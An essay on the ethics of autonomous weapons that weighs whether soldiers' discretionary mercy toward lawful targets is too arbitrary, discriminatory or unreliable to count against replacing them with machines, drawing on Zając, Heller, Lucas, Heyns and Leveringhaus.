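# Is battlefield mercy too arbitrary, discriminatory and unreliable to count against autonomous weapons?

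## What battlefield mercy is and how it entered the debate on autonomous weapons

Battlefield mercy is the choice to spare an enemy combatant whom one may lawfully kill. It became an international policy issue in the 2010s, when diplomats, lawyers and philosophers began to debate autonomous weapons and opponents of these weapons pointed out that a machine cannot feel pity. One reply is that human pity protects people poorly, because soldiers grant it according to ethnicity, rank or mood, and no one can rely on receiving it. The strength of this reply depends a good deal on what counts as mercy, because people on both sides tend to include acts that the law already requires.

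### The weapon and the law

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The draft text under discussion in Geneva in March 2026 covered systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention (Al-Monitor, 2026). In *No Right To Mercy*, one of the fullest treatments of the mercy argument, the Warsaw philosopher Maciej Zając (2020) similarly describes military robots that identify targets on their own and engage them with lethal force. A drone with a remote pilot does not meet the definition, because the pilot decides whether to fire.

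People decide what kind of target an autonomous weapon should attack, and where and when to switch it on. But no person looks at the particular man it is about to attack and decides whether to shoot. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force against them by themselves. Zając confines his discussion to attacks on individual combatants, vehicles and small military structures, the work that low-ranking soldiers do now. That is a sensible place to look for mercy, because a rifleman can let one man go in a way that the planner of a bombing campaign usually can't.

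International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its basic rule is that combatants may be targeted because of their status rather than their behaviour. An enemy soldier is a lawful target while he sleeps, eats or runs away, and the attacker does not have to show that he was dangerous at that moment. The law limits the methods of attack, banning treachery and weapons that cause needless suffering, but Zając describes killing enemy combatants as always a valid military goal, which almost always meets the further requirement of military necessity.

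The main exception is the soldier who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", through surrender, capture, wounds or shipwreck. Nobody may attack him. Sparing him is called giving quarter, and it is a duty. A soldier who shoots a man who has his hands up has committed a war crime, regardless of what he felt about it. A combatant can also gain this protection by his own act if he has a chance to surrender, but he has no such power over mercy.

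### What counts as mercy

Zając defines mercy as a "decision to spare an otherwise liable combatant from death or injury". A liable combatant here is one whom the attacker may lawfully kill. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of mercy, which covers almost any kindness to someone in trouble. For example, a medic who bandages a prisoner acts well but does not show mercy in Zając's sense, because nobody could lawfully have killed the prisoner.

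Zając's own example comes from the last days of the American Civil War. As the Confederates gave up Richmond, the Union commander Ulysses S. Grant saw their troops escaping across a bridge and chose not to bring up his artillery. He explained that he "had not the heart" to turn the guns on such a mass of beaten and fleeing men, and that he hoped to capture them soon. The troops had not surrendered, and a retreating army is a lawful target, so sparing them was mercy. Grant's motives were also partly practical. Such mixed motives are typical, so a definition of mercy should not require purely compassionate ones.

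Mercy is easy to confuse with three related ideas, but one invented case is enough to distinguish them. A soldier on a ridge has in his sights an enemy who has put down his rifle and is washing in a stream. Philosophers call a combatant who poses no immediate threat a "naked soldier", and he remains a lawful target. The soldier on the ridge shows mercy if he lowers his weapon and lets the man wash.

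- Suppose the man in the stream sees the rifle and raises his hands in surrender. Holding fire is now quarter. The soldier has no choice to make, or none that the law recognises.
- Suppose the soldier's orders say not to fire on lone men away from the front line. Orders of this sort are rules of engagement, a force's own instructions on when its members may fire, and they are often stricter than the law. A soldier who holds fire because of them is being obedient.
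- Suppose the soldier feels a rush of pity and shoots all the same. He felt compassion, the feeling for another's suffering that often moves a person to mercy, but he showed none. The reverse happens too. A soldier who holds fire because he is tired of killing, or doesn't want the paperwork, has spared a man without feeling anything much for him.

When an enemy has not surrendered and neither law nor orders require a soldier to hold fire, the soldier still has the discretion to do so. Mercy is one use of that discretion.

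The line between mercy and legal compliance is less clear than the stream case suggests. IHL does not permit killing that plainly serves no military purpose, and Zając suspects that many of the morally best acts of sparing would prove, on closer examination, to be acts of obedience to the principle of military necessity. If he is right, some of what people admire as mercy is legal compliance, and a machine that complied with the law would have to show the same restraint. He thinks such cases arise mainly when the spared man poses little threat in either the short or the long run, but soldiers seldom know that about a stranger.

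It is also hard to separate mercy from orders. Zając notes that even if machines did the shooting, commanders could still adjust the rules of engagement, and he counts this as a surviving opportunity for mercy. In one sense it is, since a commander who forbids his force to fire on children spares people he might have killed. But he does so in advance, for a class of people he will never see. Much of the later disagreement starts with how people judge such orders. Those who think mercy matters because one person faces another will not accept them as a substitute, while those who mainly care how many people survive may prefer them.

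People easily confuse the terms because the two kinds of conduct usually go together in human beings. Zając observes that a soldier who spares an armed enemy is also likely to treat prisoners and civilians decently, and that it may be psychologically unlikely for troops to obey IHL in full while never showing any mercy. People therefore think well of mercy partly because of the good conduct that usually comes with it. A machine has no psychology of that kind, so one could build a weapon that respected every surrender and never spared a lawful target. To judge what would be lost by using such a weapon, one has to value mercy apart from that other good conduct.

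### How mercy entered the debate

The early case against autonomous weapons rested largely on the law. Critics said a machine could not tell a soldier from a farmer or notice that a wounded man had stopped fighting. Nearly everyone agrees that such a machine would be unacceptable, and Zając says this is true of both camps. Zając traces the turn toward arguments from human dignity to the worry that machines might one day comply with IHL, which would remove the legal objection.

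He sorts the dignity arguments into four groups: that machines choose their targets in a defective way, that killing by machine treats people as objects, that it fails to appreciate the value of a life, and that it leaves no room for mercy. He argues that most of these either fail or restate older objections. He thinks only the mercy argument succeeds as a separate objection, though it is far too weak to justify a ban. This is a notable concession from an opponent, because it means the mercy argument would apply even if engineers built the weapon they hope for, one that never breaks the law.

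Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, had raised a version of the point in 2013, and the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus developed another in 2016. The most prominent institution to take it up was the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC argued that handing a machine the decision to fire removes the chance that a person will show restraint even when force would be lawful.

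The argument from mercy is that soldiers sometimes decline to kill people they may lawfully kill, whereas an autonomous weapon that has identified a lawful target attacks it unless someone has programmed it not to. So if these weapons take over the shooting, some people will die whom a soldier would have spared, and this counts against the weapons. How much it counts depends on how often soldiers hold fire, whom they spare, how much this harms their own side, and whether programmers could build similar restraint into the weapons.

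Governments have meanwhile discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, but they have not produced a treaty specific to autonomous weapons. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted those rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed and the agreement left the question open, as Farge reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Russia refused the verb "negotiate", so states will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding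 instrument.

Mercy figures only indirectly in these talks. According to Al-Monitor, the March draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" as a means of ensuring that the weapons comply with IHL. Mercy goes beyond what IHL requires. But a person kept involved to ensure compliance might also be able to show mercy, depending on how much that person sees and how late he can intervene.

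### Arbitrary, discriminatory, unreliable

Critics of the mercy argument usually make a single objection, that human mercy is too capricious and biased to rely on. This objection combines the claims that mercy is arbitrary, that it is discriminatory and that it is unreliable. These claims need to be assessed separately because evidence for one may not support the others.

Mercy is arbitrary when a soldier spares someone for no relevant reason. A sniper might let a man go on Monday because a cheerful letter has come from home, then on Tuesday, with no letter, shoot another man in the same spot doing the same thing. Nothing about the two men explains why one is alive. Researchers could use memoirs and interviews to study whether real mercy is like this or whether soldiers respond to something that matters, such as the target's youth or helplessness. But even if all mercy turned out to depend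 on mood, whether this wrongs the man who dies on Tuesday would remain a question for moral philosophy, which military history can't settle. He had no claim to be spared, and he would be no better off if the sniper had shot Monday's man as well.

Mercy can also be discriminatory, when the reason for sparing someone is a forbidden one. Suppose a sergeant at a checkpoint lets enemy stragglers escape if they speak his language but fires on those who belong to a minority he despises. He may be perfectly consistent, and that makes his conduct worse. Evidence of discriminatory mercy has to compare how often soldiers spared members of different groups in similar circumstances, because a single case can neither establish a pattern nor refute one. A defender of human discretion can't dismiss this kind of mercy as luck, since the people who are never spared can fairly say that their enemies value their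 lives less than other people's. He might reply that the remedy is better training, stricter orders or punishment, or that taking mercy away from everyone does nothing for the despised minority, but he would have to argue for either reply.

The last complaint, that mercy is unreliable, concerns how often it happens and how predictable it is. Soldiers on a front might get a thousand lawful chances to kill a man who poses no immediate threat, and hold fire in ten of them, always for a decent reason and without regard to ethnicity. Their mercy would be neither arbitrary nor discriminatory, but a combatant would be foolish to rely on it. The relevant evidence is how often soldiers spare people and whether that rate holds up under fear, exhaustion, and orders to press on. A low rate weakens the mercy argument but doesn't reverse it, because ten men spared is more than none. Unreliability favours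 machines only if machines would spare more. If thirty of the thousand targets were unarmed men washing in streams, a weapon that could recognise them and had a rule against attacking them would spare thirty men to the soldiers' ten, while a weapon without such a rule would spare none.

Mercy can have one of these faults without the others. A soldier who tossed a coin to decide whether to spare each enemy would be arbitrary, but he would treat all groups alike and spare about half of the enemies, far more than anyone expects of real soldiers. The sergeant at the checkpoint discriminates, but people who speak his language can rely on his mercy. Critics and defenders of mercy therefore need separate evidence for how often soldiers spare people and for whether they favour their own kind.

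Some critics of autonomous weapons also use the word "arbitrary", applying it to the way machines choose targets. Zając answers that a process can't be both reliably lawful and arbitrary, and that these critics really doubt whether machines can comply with the law. His answer works for the question of whom one may kill, but not for the question of whom to spare, because the law leaves that choice open and a soldier can make it on a whim without breaking any rule.

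Participants in this dispute fall roughly into three camps. Sceptics about mercy, such as Zając and the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, hold that human mercy is too flawed or too harmful for its loss to count heavily against autonomous weapons. Defenders of discretion, such as Heyns and Leveringhaus, want the person at the trigger to remain free not to kill. Advocates of rule-based restraint would set in advance the conditions for holding fire and build them into the weapon, so that it applies them the same way in every case.

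## The case that human mercy is a poor safeguard

People who think mercy counts for little against autonomous weapons seldom set out their whole case in one place. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, covers most of it in about five pages. Zając adds an argument about who pays when a soldier spares an enemy, and other writers supply single steps. Put together from their words, and made as strong as those words allow, the objection runs like this:

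1. No combatant has a right to mercy. Nothing in IHL "requires sparing a combatant who is otherwise lawfully targetable", as Heller puts it.
2. Soldiers rarely get the chance to show mercy, and rarely take it when they do. Heller calls most modern warfare "remote" and cites a figure of nearly 90% for soldiers who will kill in combat when the law allows it.
3. Pity comes with anger and fear, and its benefits are "far outweighed by the costs of negative emotions such as stress and anger", again in Heller's words.
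4. A spared enemy can kill someone later, so mercy by ordinary soldiers is, in Zając's phrase, "on average of negative moral value".
5. Soldiers distribute mercy unevenly. According to Cantrell (2021), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, wartime propaganda turns the enemy into an "other", which makes him easier to kill.
6. Weapons have no need of pity. "We merely need them to be safe and reliable", writes the military ethicist George Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, and to follow the law and their rules of engagement.

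Conclusion: the loss of human mercy is at most a weak reason to reject autonomous weapons.

Each of these premises somewhat weakens the mercy argument on its own, so someone who rejects one or two of them may still accept the conclusion. The premises also differ considerably in quality.

### No right to be spared

Some opponents of autonomous weapons have claimed that the law requires compassion. Peter Asaro, a leader of the effort to ban the weapons, wrote that IHL explicitly requires combatants to apply compassion. Heller replies that this is wrong. The claim can only be about sparing combatants, since killing civilians on purpose is unlawful with or without compassion. IHL leaves the decision to spare a lawful target to the soldier's own ethics. Heller is right about the law, and many of his opponents agree, including Leveringhaus, who thinks sparing a lawful target may be desirable but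 is not obligatory.

Zając extends the point from law to morality. He accepts that every human being has intrinsic worth, and argues that an enemy soldier can therefore demand the protections IHL already gives him, but not that the person shooting at him have the right thoughts or feelings. If the soldier has no chance to surrender, Zając adds, the fault most likely lies with his own commanders, who punish men for trying or send them to fight in places such as submarines, where surrender is hardly possible.

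This shows that a machine doesn't wrong the man it kills by having no pity for him, but the mercy argument doesn't depend on such a wrong. Nobody has a right to a stranger's kidney, yet a law that stopped people from giving kidneys to strangers would lead to deaths, and those deaths would count against the law. Likewise, if autonomous weapons kill men whom soldiers would have let go, those deaths may be a loss even though the men had no claim to be spared. A sceptic has to argue from numbers and consequences to show that the loss is small.

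### Killing from a distance

Heller accuses defenders of mercy of anachronism. They picture a soldier who looks into an enemy's eyes and decides not to kill him, but a bombardier dropping bombs from 25,000 feet or a rocket crew firing at a target 50 miles away sees no one to pity. Heller thinks compassion is scarcely more relevant to a drone pilot on another continent, whose targets look like "little more than moving smudges on a video screen".

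In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher made a similar point by asking whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the officer in charge of the aircraft could, in theory, relent, a question Heller quotes. This is an objection to Heyns's view that the worst part of death by machine is losing the hope of a reprieve, since people under a bomber have little or no such hope either.

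Birnbacher made his question conditional on the hope of mercy being as futile with the human commander as with the machine. It probably is for a terror bomber, whose purpose is to kill civilians. (A crew that turned back would be obeying the law, not showing mercy.) The condition is much less plausible for a rifleman a hundred metres from a man who hasn't seen him. The bomber example therefore shows that a purely theoretical chance of mercy is worth nothing, but it shows very little about small but real chances.

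Because distance limits mercy, how much mercy is lost depends on which humans the machine replaces. An autonomous missile that replaces a long-range rocket crew removes hardly any mercy from the battlefield, but a small armed robot that replaces an infantry patrol may remove some. Heller grants that most wars still involve infantry.

### Anger, fear and the balance of lives

Heller's most ambitious claim is that other emotions do more harm in war than compassion does good. A soldier who can feel pity can also feel rage and panic, and a machine feels none of these. Even Heyns conceded that autonomous weapons would not act out of "revenge, panic, anger, spite, prejudice or fear".

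Heller draws on a large body of research in military psychology to show how badly people perform in these states:

- H. R. Lieberman and colleagues put experienced US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat, with little sleep, extreme weather, hard physical work and verbal abuse from superiors. Their vigilance, reaction times, reasoning and memory all suffered, by more than they would have from drunkenness or sedatives.
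- Katherine Gamble and colleagues ran infantry through a realistic course on which they had to decide whether to shoot. Under high stress the soldiers shot at more targets, friend or foe.
- Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues made police officers anxious and showed them suspects who either had a gun or were giving themselves up. The share of wrong decisions almost doubled, to nearly 20%.
- Rolf Larsen found that 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom they could not positively identify as combatants.

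In a study that Heller cites, angry American soldiers were more likely than others to kick and hit noncombatants and to damage property for no reason. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has proposed training such reactions away, but Heller reports that research for the US Army and for Canada's defence department found little that works under the pressure of combat.

The campaign group Human Rights Watch has called compassion "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". Heller replies that compassion can't prevent mistakes, and he cites Gregory McNeal's estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He also points to an Early Warning Project list of 20 conflict locations where more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed. He concludes that soldiers almost certainly fail to show compassion far more often than they show it.

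Heller may well be right, but his evidence supports a narrower claim. The experiments mostly measure errors about whom one may shoot. They are a reason to think that a good enough machine would obey the law better than a frightened man, and Heller uses them that way in the longest part of his article. They don't measure how often soldiers spare someone they have correctly identified as a lawful target. The comparison of deaths has a similar gap, because nobody records the shots that soldiers choose not to fire.

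A defender of mercy can even cite the figure for misidentification. Suppose a soldier wrongly believes the man in his sights is a fighter, but spares him because he looks young and frightened. The soldier has saved a civilian, though he thinks he spared an enemy. The more often soldiers mistake civilians for combatants, the more often this will happen.

The massacres are harder to fit into the comparison than Heller allows. Some people who kill civilians have lost their tempers, but others are carrying out a policy, and a machine that can't get angry could still carry out that policy. Heller replies that programmers could build weapons that refuse to attack anyone they identify as a civilian, even under orders. That would help in an army that wanted such weapons, but a government planning a massacre would presumably order weapons without that restriction.

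The argument that pity can't be separated from other human emotions still holds, because no army can staff a checkpoint with people who feel pity but never fear. If an autonomous weapon committed far fewer unlawful killings than soldiers do, soldiers would have to perform a great many acts of mercy to make up the difference, and nobody in this debate has shown that they do.

### When the spared man fights on

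Compassion can also have bad results. Heller gives the example of British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War who scared off an unwary German instead of shooting him. This annoyed their sergeant, who expected the man's friends to learn where the trenches were. Soldiers can't know what someone they spare will do next, and Heller points out that the German may have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews. Leveringhaus suggested that mercy is unlikely to undermine an army's effectiveness, but Heller thinks this is true only while mercy is rare. If enough soldiers decline to kill the enemy, their side will lose, which is a terrible outcome if it is resisting aggression.

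Combined with the claim that mercy is rare, this creates a dilemma. If soldiers seldom show mercy, little is lost when machines replace them, and if they often do, they endanger their own cause. The dilemma has some force against anyone who wants soldiers to spare every enemy who isn't shooting at that moment, but less against people who want them to spare some. Whether an act of mercy does more good than harm depends mainly on who is spared and what he is likely to do. The number of similar acts elsewhere matters little until it is large enough to affect the war.

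A merciful soldier may also be failing his own side. *Battlefield Mercy*, an article on acts that go beyond duty in war, describes restraint between combatants as more than a soldier owes the enemy, but possibly a breach of his other duties, including the duty "to injure and kill the enemy whenever possible". Zając focuses on who bears the risk. The soldier who lets a man go may never meet him again, but the man may later face someone else in that soldier's army who never agreed to the risk.

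Zając illustrates this with what happened after Grant let the Confederates escape across the bridge. Over the following week, the units he had spared fought his men in some of the most desperate combat of the war. Grant worried that they would get away and become a guerrilla force, which would have been extremely disruptive. They did not, which Zając attributes to great effort, luck and decisions that were not Grant's. In Zając's view, sparing them risked the lives of Grant's soldiers and slightly lowered his chances of achieving his military goals.

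Zając argues that Grant was in an unusually good position to be merciful, because he knew the tactical and strategic situation and could estimate the danger. He also had the legal authority to expose his soldiers to extra risk, though Zając is less sure that he had the moral authority. A private has neither the knowledge nor the authority. If even Grant's mercy did serious harm, a private's should turn out worse, so Zając expects such acts to do more harm than good on average. This applies only if the soldiers' side is pursuing morally good goals. If it isn't, he says, they probably shouldn't be fighting at all.

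The story of Grant shows that mercy can cause harm, and that the harm may fall on people other than the one who shows mercy. It can't show that the harm outweighed the good. That would require comparing the number of Union soldiers who died that week because of Grant's decision with the number of Confederates who would have died on the bridge under artillery fire, and Zając gives neither number. The war in Virginia was over within days, so Grant's restraint quite possibly prevented more deaths than it caused, even before counting the goodwill that Zając thinks it was meant to produce.

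The inference from Grant to the private is also weak. Grant released an army that had its officers and weapons and could fight as an army the next day, while a private who lowers his rifle releases one man. The private doesn't know the strategic situation, but he can see things headquarters can't, such as whether the man has a weapon within reach or looks about fifteen. Those details may matter more than the state of the campaign when the decision concerns a single life. The private's lack of authority is a better argument, since it holds however much he can see.

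Grant is also an odd example because he was a commander. The autonomous weapons Zając discusses would replace soldiers at the bottom of the hierarchy, and he expects people to remain in charge further up. A modern Grant could still refuse to send the machines to the bridge, just as the real one refused to bring up the guns. The example is therefore evidence about the drawbacks of a kind of mercy that the weapons wouldn't remove.

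Mercy can do more harm than good on average even when many individual acts of mercy are good. If soldiers spare the wrong people half the time, their commanders might do better to teach them whom to spare than to try to end the practice.

### Conscripts, children and slaves

Zając thinks mercy is sometimes justified. He believes common intuitions about it were largely correct for the First World War, which he treats as unjust on both sides. Many soldiers in the trenches were conscripts who faced heavy punishment if they refused to serve, and sparing an enemy who posed no immediate threat could lead to an unspoken local truce that protected everyone. Even soldiers fighting a just war have some reason to spare conscripts where they can, and the more their government coerced them, the stronger that reason is. But it has limits, because a wholly innocent enemy who is spared may go on to kill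 an equally innocent comrade.

Zając finds the case for mercy strongest with child soldiers. He cites Paul Scharre's story of his small unit watching a village full of Taliban activity when the enemy used a six-year-old child as a spotter. Leaving the child alone meant failing the mission and risking an attack by a much larger force, but the soldiers refused to treat killing the child as a real option. Zając accepts that an autonomous weapon would treat a child soldier like any other combatant unless someone had programmed or commanded it to do otherwise. He puts "slave soldiers" in the same category, meaning people who fight because someone has credibly threatened to kill them and their families.

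These exceptions are larger than he suggests. He doubts that the problem is common, but he counts most if not all North Korean military personnel as slave soldiers, and North Korea has one of the largest armies in the world. In a war against North Korea, the exception would cover nearly all enemy soldiers.

Zając suggests that commanders could give the weapons stricter rules of engagement where such fighters are likely to appear, and that human soldiers accompanying the machines could switch them out of autonomous mode. He also predicts that the problem will fade, because autonomous weapons will make it futile to send poorly trained people against them. He notes that cavalry charges eventually stopped after the invention of the machine gun. But generals sent infantry against machine guns throughout the First World War, and a government willing to enslave its soldiers may also be willing to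 send them into futile attacks.

A human soldier who spares an enemy child may be risking a comrade's life. When only machines are in the front line, no comrade's life is at stake there, and Zając says the side using them can go to far greater lengths to capture or free the child. The same reasoning applies, at least in part, to adults. A man whom a robot does not shoot may still threaten civilians or troops in the rear, but there are no soldiers beside the robot for him to kill. The best reason to be wary of mercy in human soldiers is that it shifts risk onto their comrades, and that reason gets weaker as machines take over the fighting. Restraint then endangers fewer soldiers than it ever has, which makes a weapon that shows none harder to excuse.

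### Safe, reliable and lawful

Lucas was writing about a dispute over whether engineers could give weapons something like a conscience. The roboticist Ronald Arkin was trying to do so, and Sharkey was sceptical. Lucas thought the dispute was largely beside the point. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical", he wrote, let alone more humane than people. He said they should carry out their programmed purposes without error or accident, and their programming should conform to international law and the force's rules of engagement. He proposed measuring success by the "Arkin test", which requires a machine to do demonstrably at least as well as humans performing similar tasks in similar circumstances. Heller quotes a later version of the passage in his reply to the argument from compassion.

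Lucas's test is a sensible answer to people who think a weapon must be a moral agent before anyone may use it. As an answer to the argument from mercy, it assumes that lawful killing is good enough, which is the point in dispute. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law better than soldiers do, but object that the machines would "systematically apply force to the full extent legally authorized". Lucas's test doesn't account for this objection, because he defines success as compliance with legal constraints. A force of robots that killed every lawful target would fully meet his standard, even if the soldiers it replaced had been sparing one in twenty.

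When critics call human mercy unreliable, they mean that an enemy soldier can't count on receiving it. Lucas uses "reliable" to mean that a commander can count on the weapon to do what its programmers intended. A weapon can be perfectly reliable in this sense and never spare an enemy soldier. Whether it spares anyone depends on the rules people have written for it, and Lucas's standard is compatible with generous rules or with none.

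### Rare and costly is not the same as arbitrary

Most of this case concerns how seldom soldiers show mercy and how much harm it may cause. These points, including those about distance and high firing rates, give us no reason to think soldiers are arbitrary or racially biased in choosing among the people they could spare.

The sceptics' own examples suggest that mercy is less arbitrary than they claim. Grant held back because the Confederates were beaten and fleeing, and he expected to capture them soon. The British soldiers at Anzio faced an enemy who was off his guard and threatening nobody at that moment. These may have been bad decisions, but the reasons for them had to do with the enemy's situation, and another soldier could understand and apply those reasons.

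Heller argues from rarity, cost and bad results, and Zając from rights and cost. Neither rests his case on soldiers sparing some groups and killing others. Of these writers, Cantrell comes closest to that argument, in a short passage saying that humans have a poor record of showing mercy on a large scale, though it does happen between individuals. He blames propaganda that dehumanizes the enemy, citing the British and American habit of calling Germans "Huns" in the First World War and American soldiers' slurs for the Vietnamese. He argues that a weapon that followed the law and killed only from military necessity could do better.

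Cantrell's examples suggest that hatred lowers mercy towards an entire enemy nation, but they don't show that soldiers in the same war, faced with similar men in similar situations, spared those of one ethnicity and shot those of another. He also gives no rates, and an insult is weak evidence of how soldiers acted. MacIntosh (2014) argues more directly from bias, saying that we should automate the enforcement of law as far as possible because designers can build automata without human biases, but that argument is about enforcing rules in general. *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, mentions that people sometimes blame emotions for "unpredictable, erratic human behaviour", but defends those emotions as indispensable to moral reasoning.

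The objection that mercy is arbitrary and discriminatory has to be reconstructed, and the best material for it is in Heller's section on anger. He cites research by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues that found that people angered by one event go on to blame others who had nothing to do with it. He also reports that anger makes people rely on inaccurate stereotypes when they guess what others are thinking. Heller uses these findings to predict mistakes about who is a combatant. But if a soldier's willingness to spare depends on his feelings, the first finding is also a reason to expect arbitrary mercy, since he might kill a man because of an ambush in which the man took no part. The second is a reason to expect discriminatory mercy, since stereotypes are about groups.

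That makes the charge plausible, but establishing it would still require evidence about whom soldiers have actually spared. It would also require the moral premise that uneven mercy wrongs the people who don't receive it. That premise is in tension with another part of the sceptical case, because Zając insists that no combatant has a right to mercy. If he is right, a soldier who is denied mercy has not been denied anything he was owed, and he can't complain simply because another man was luckier. He could object only to the reason, as someone with no right to a charity's money could object if it turned away applicants of his race.

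## The case for leaving the decision to a person

Sceptics judge mercy by how many people soldiers spare and how much doing so harms their own side. Defenders of discretion are mostly willing to argue about these results, but some also think it matters in itself that whoever is about to kill a person can decide not to.

Suppose an army replaces its infantry patrols with robots. The robots prevent 100 unlawful killings that the soldiers would have committed, but they also kill 20 lawful targets whom the soldiers would have spared. Someone who counts only lives should welcome the net gain of 80. Someone who also values discretion for its own sake agrees that the robots save 80 lives, but thinks the army has given up something valuable. He might still accept the exchange because 80 lives is a lot. The two are more likely to disagree if the robots prevent only 21 unlawful killings, for a net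 gain of one.

### A decision that someone can still change

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) calls his version of this view the Argument from Human Agency. Whoever programs an autonomous weapon to attack a category of targets, such as enemy combatants, has made a general decision to kill. The weapon then selects one member of that category and attacks him. Leveringhaus calls this selection a "micro-choice".

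A commander who uses soldiers also makes a general decision to kill, but each soldier can refuse to carry it out until he fires. Leveringhaus notes that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even under orders, and he treats this ability to refuse as the difference between human and machine agency. Without the soldier, nobody can revise the decision once the weapon is on its way. According to MacIntosh, the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell likewise regards the moment just before a weapon takes effect as the last chance to reconsider.

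Autonomous weapons can be hard to predict, and Leveringhaus accepts that nobody may know when, where or whom one will kill. But unpredictability doesn't give a weapon a soldier's freedom not to attack. A soldier who could attack any of three men can leave them all alone, but the weapon will still attack one of them, even if nobody can predict which.

Armies do not officially grant soldiers this freedom. *Battlefield Mercy* points out that American military law allows the death penalty for a combatant who wilfully fails to do his utmost to engage the enemy. A soldier who spares a lawful target may therefore be breaking his own country's law, though not IHL. But Leveringhaus's argument is about what a soldier is able to do, whether or not his army approves.

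Leveringhaus says holding fire is only sometimes desirable, and he accepts that strong reasons can count against keeping a human in place. *Battlefield Mercy* also defends mercy, but it calls restraint unjust when the enemy poses an imminent and significant physical danger. For example, a soldier wrongs his own platoon if he pities a man setting up a machine gun and lets him finish.

Leveringhaus responds to the objection that most soldiers already fight from too far away to show mercy by saying that even the pilot of a high-altitude bomber has to decide whether to push the button. He admits that someone supervising a fast automatic weapon may have almost no chance of overriding it, but he takes this to show that many existing weapons are more troubling than people assume. This is consistent, but it makes the argument less specific to autonomous weapons, because it also applies to landmines,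 which leave no one to reconsider and involve no artificial intelligence.

Leveringhaus accepts that a large enough reduction in casualties could outweigh the loss of human agency, because killing a combatant by machine breaks no obligation to the combatant. (An objection based on human dignity would be stronger in this respect, because many philosophers who make such objections don't allow dignity to be traded for lives.) He concludes only that his argument raises the "justificatory bar", so that defenders of the weapons have to show large humanitarian gains to justify replacing people with them. He doesn't say how large, but in the example of the patrols a net gain of 80 lives might be enough, and a net gain of one presumably wouldn't be.

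Zając classifies this as an argument about consequences and partly accepts it, agreeing that replacing soldiers with machines would remove an obstacle to unjust wars and authoritarian rule, because machines would never refuse to fight on the grounds that a war was unjust. Soldiers who refuse unlawful orders are using a related freedom. Zając doesn't connect the point about unjust wars with his claim that mercy by ordinary soldiers does more harm than good, which he limits to armies with good aims. On most accounts of just war, at least one side in any war is in the wrong, and that side can buy autonomous weapons too. Its soldiers fight anyway, and it is better if some of them hold back.

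Heyns (2017) gives an example of this, although he uses it for a different purpose. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler could have shot down a damaged Allied B-17 bomber and qualified for a Knight's Cross. Instead he escorted it to safety to keep other Germans from firing on it. The bomber's crew might have flown again, which would have been a reason not to spare them if Germany had been fighting for a good cause. An autonomous interceptor would have served Germany better by shooting the bomber down, but most people would think that result worse.

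### The hope of a reprieve

Heyns is more concerned with the target of an autonomous weapon, who he argues has no way, "futile or not", of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He concedes that many targets in modern war have no real chance of doing so anyway, but says that until now the possibility has never been completely closed off, and people could at least hope. He thinks hope is basic to human psychology, and that giving machines the power of life and death could change how far people experience the world as a place where mercy can be found.

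If hope matters because it might be fulfilled, its value depends on how often soldiers relent, and the argument is mostly about lives again. If hope is valuable even when it is false, a man under a bomber benefits from believing that the crew might take pity on him, although they can't see him. A government could provide that benefit by keeping secret which of its weapons are autonomous, which can't be what Heyns wants. Often the target wouldn't know whether a weapon was autonomous anyway. In The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired US Army colonel C. Anthony Pfaff observes that an Islamic State fighter wouldn't know whether a person or a machine had sent the bomb that struck him.

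Heyns is more persuasive about people who have not been attacked. He suggests that knowing a machine may someday target them affects people's dignity now. Villagers who know that the robots patrolling their valley can't be moved by anything they say have lost something, even if the robots never fire. But they may also have gained something, since robots do not rape and, as Heyns noted in his 2013 report to the United Nations, would not torture civilians unless someone had programmed them to. People who have lived under a brutal occupying army might well prefer robots because they can't hate, even though human soldiers might show pity.

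### Rising above the minimum

Heyns also argued, in paragraph 97 of the same United Nations report, that it is dangerous to judge autonomous weapons by the minimum standards set for human soldiers. Soldiers have a "capacity for depravity" and often fall below the minimum, he wrote, but they sometimes rise above it. He warned that "we may risk giving up on hope for a better world" if they were replaced by machines that could do no better than the minimum.

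In his 2017 article, Heyns describes two thresholds that a killing in war has to pass. It must meet the legal minimum, and a human being must then judge it necessary and warranted in the particular case. Autonomous weapons remove the second threshold, where someone who finds a killing "lawful but awful" can decide against it. Heyns thinks the arms market may favour weapons that use all the force the law allows.

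Zając answers that paragraph 97 describes a problem only if there is some limit that machines can never surpass and human soldiers are free of it. He doubts the second condition, since hard-wired features of human nature may limit soldiers just as firmly. Even if both conditions held, he would use machines until soldiers improved enough to overtake them, and after that wherever machines still did better or the moral demands were lower.

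This is a good answer if Heyns means that machines can't be made to behave better than the legal minimum. But he was also worried about what people would calibrate them to do. An army whose weapons meet the legal minimum may never ask for more, even if the weapons could do better. If the problem is that designers will aim too low, though, they could aim higher, and Heyns's objection then becomes an argument for more restrained machines.

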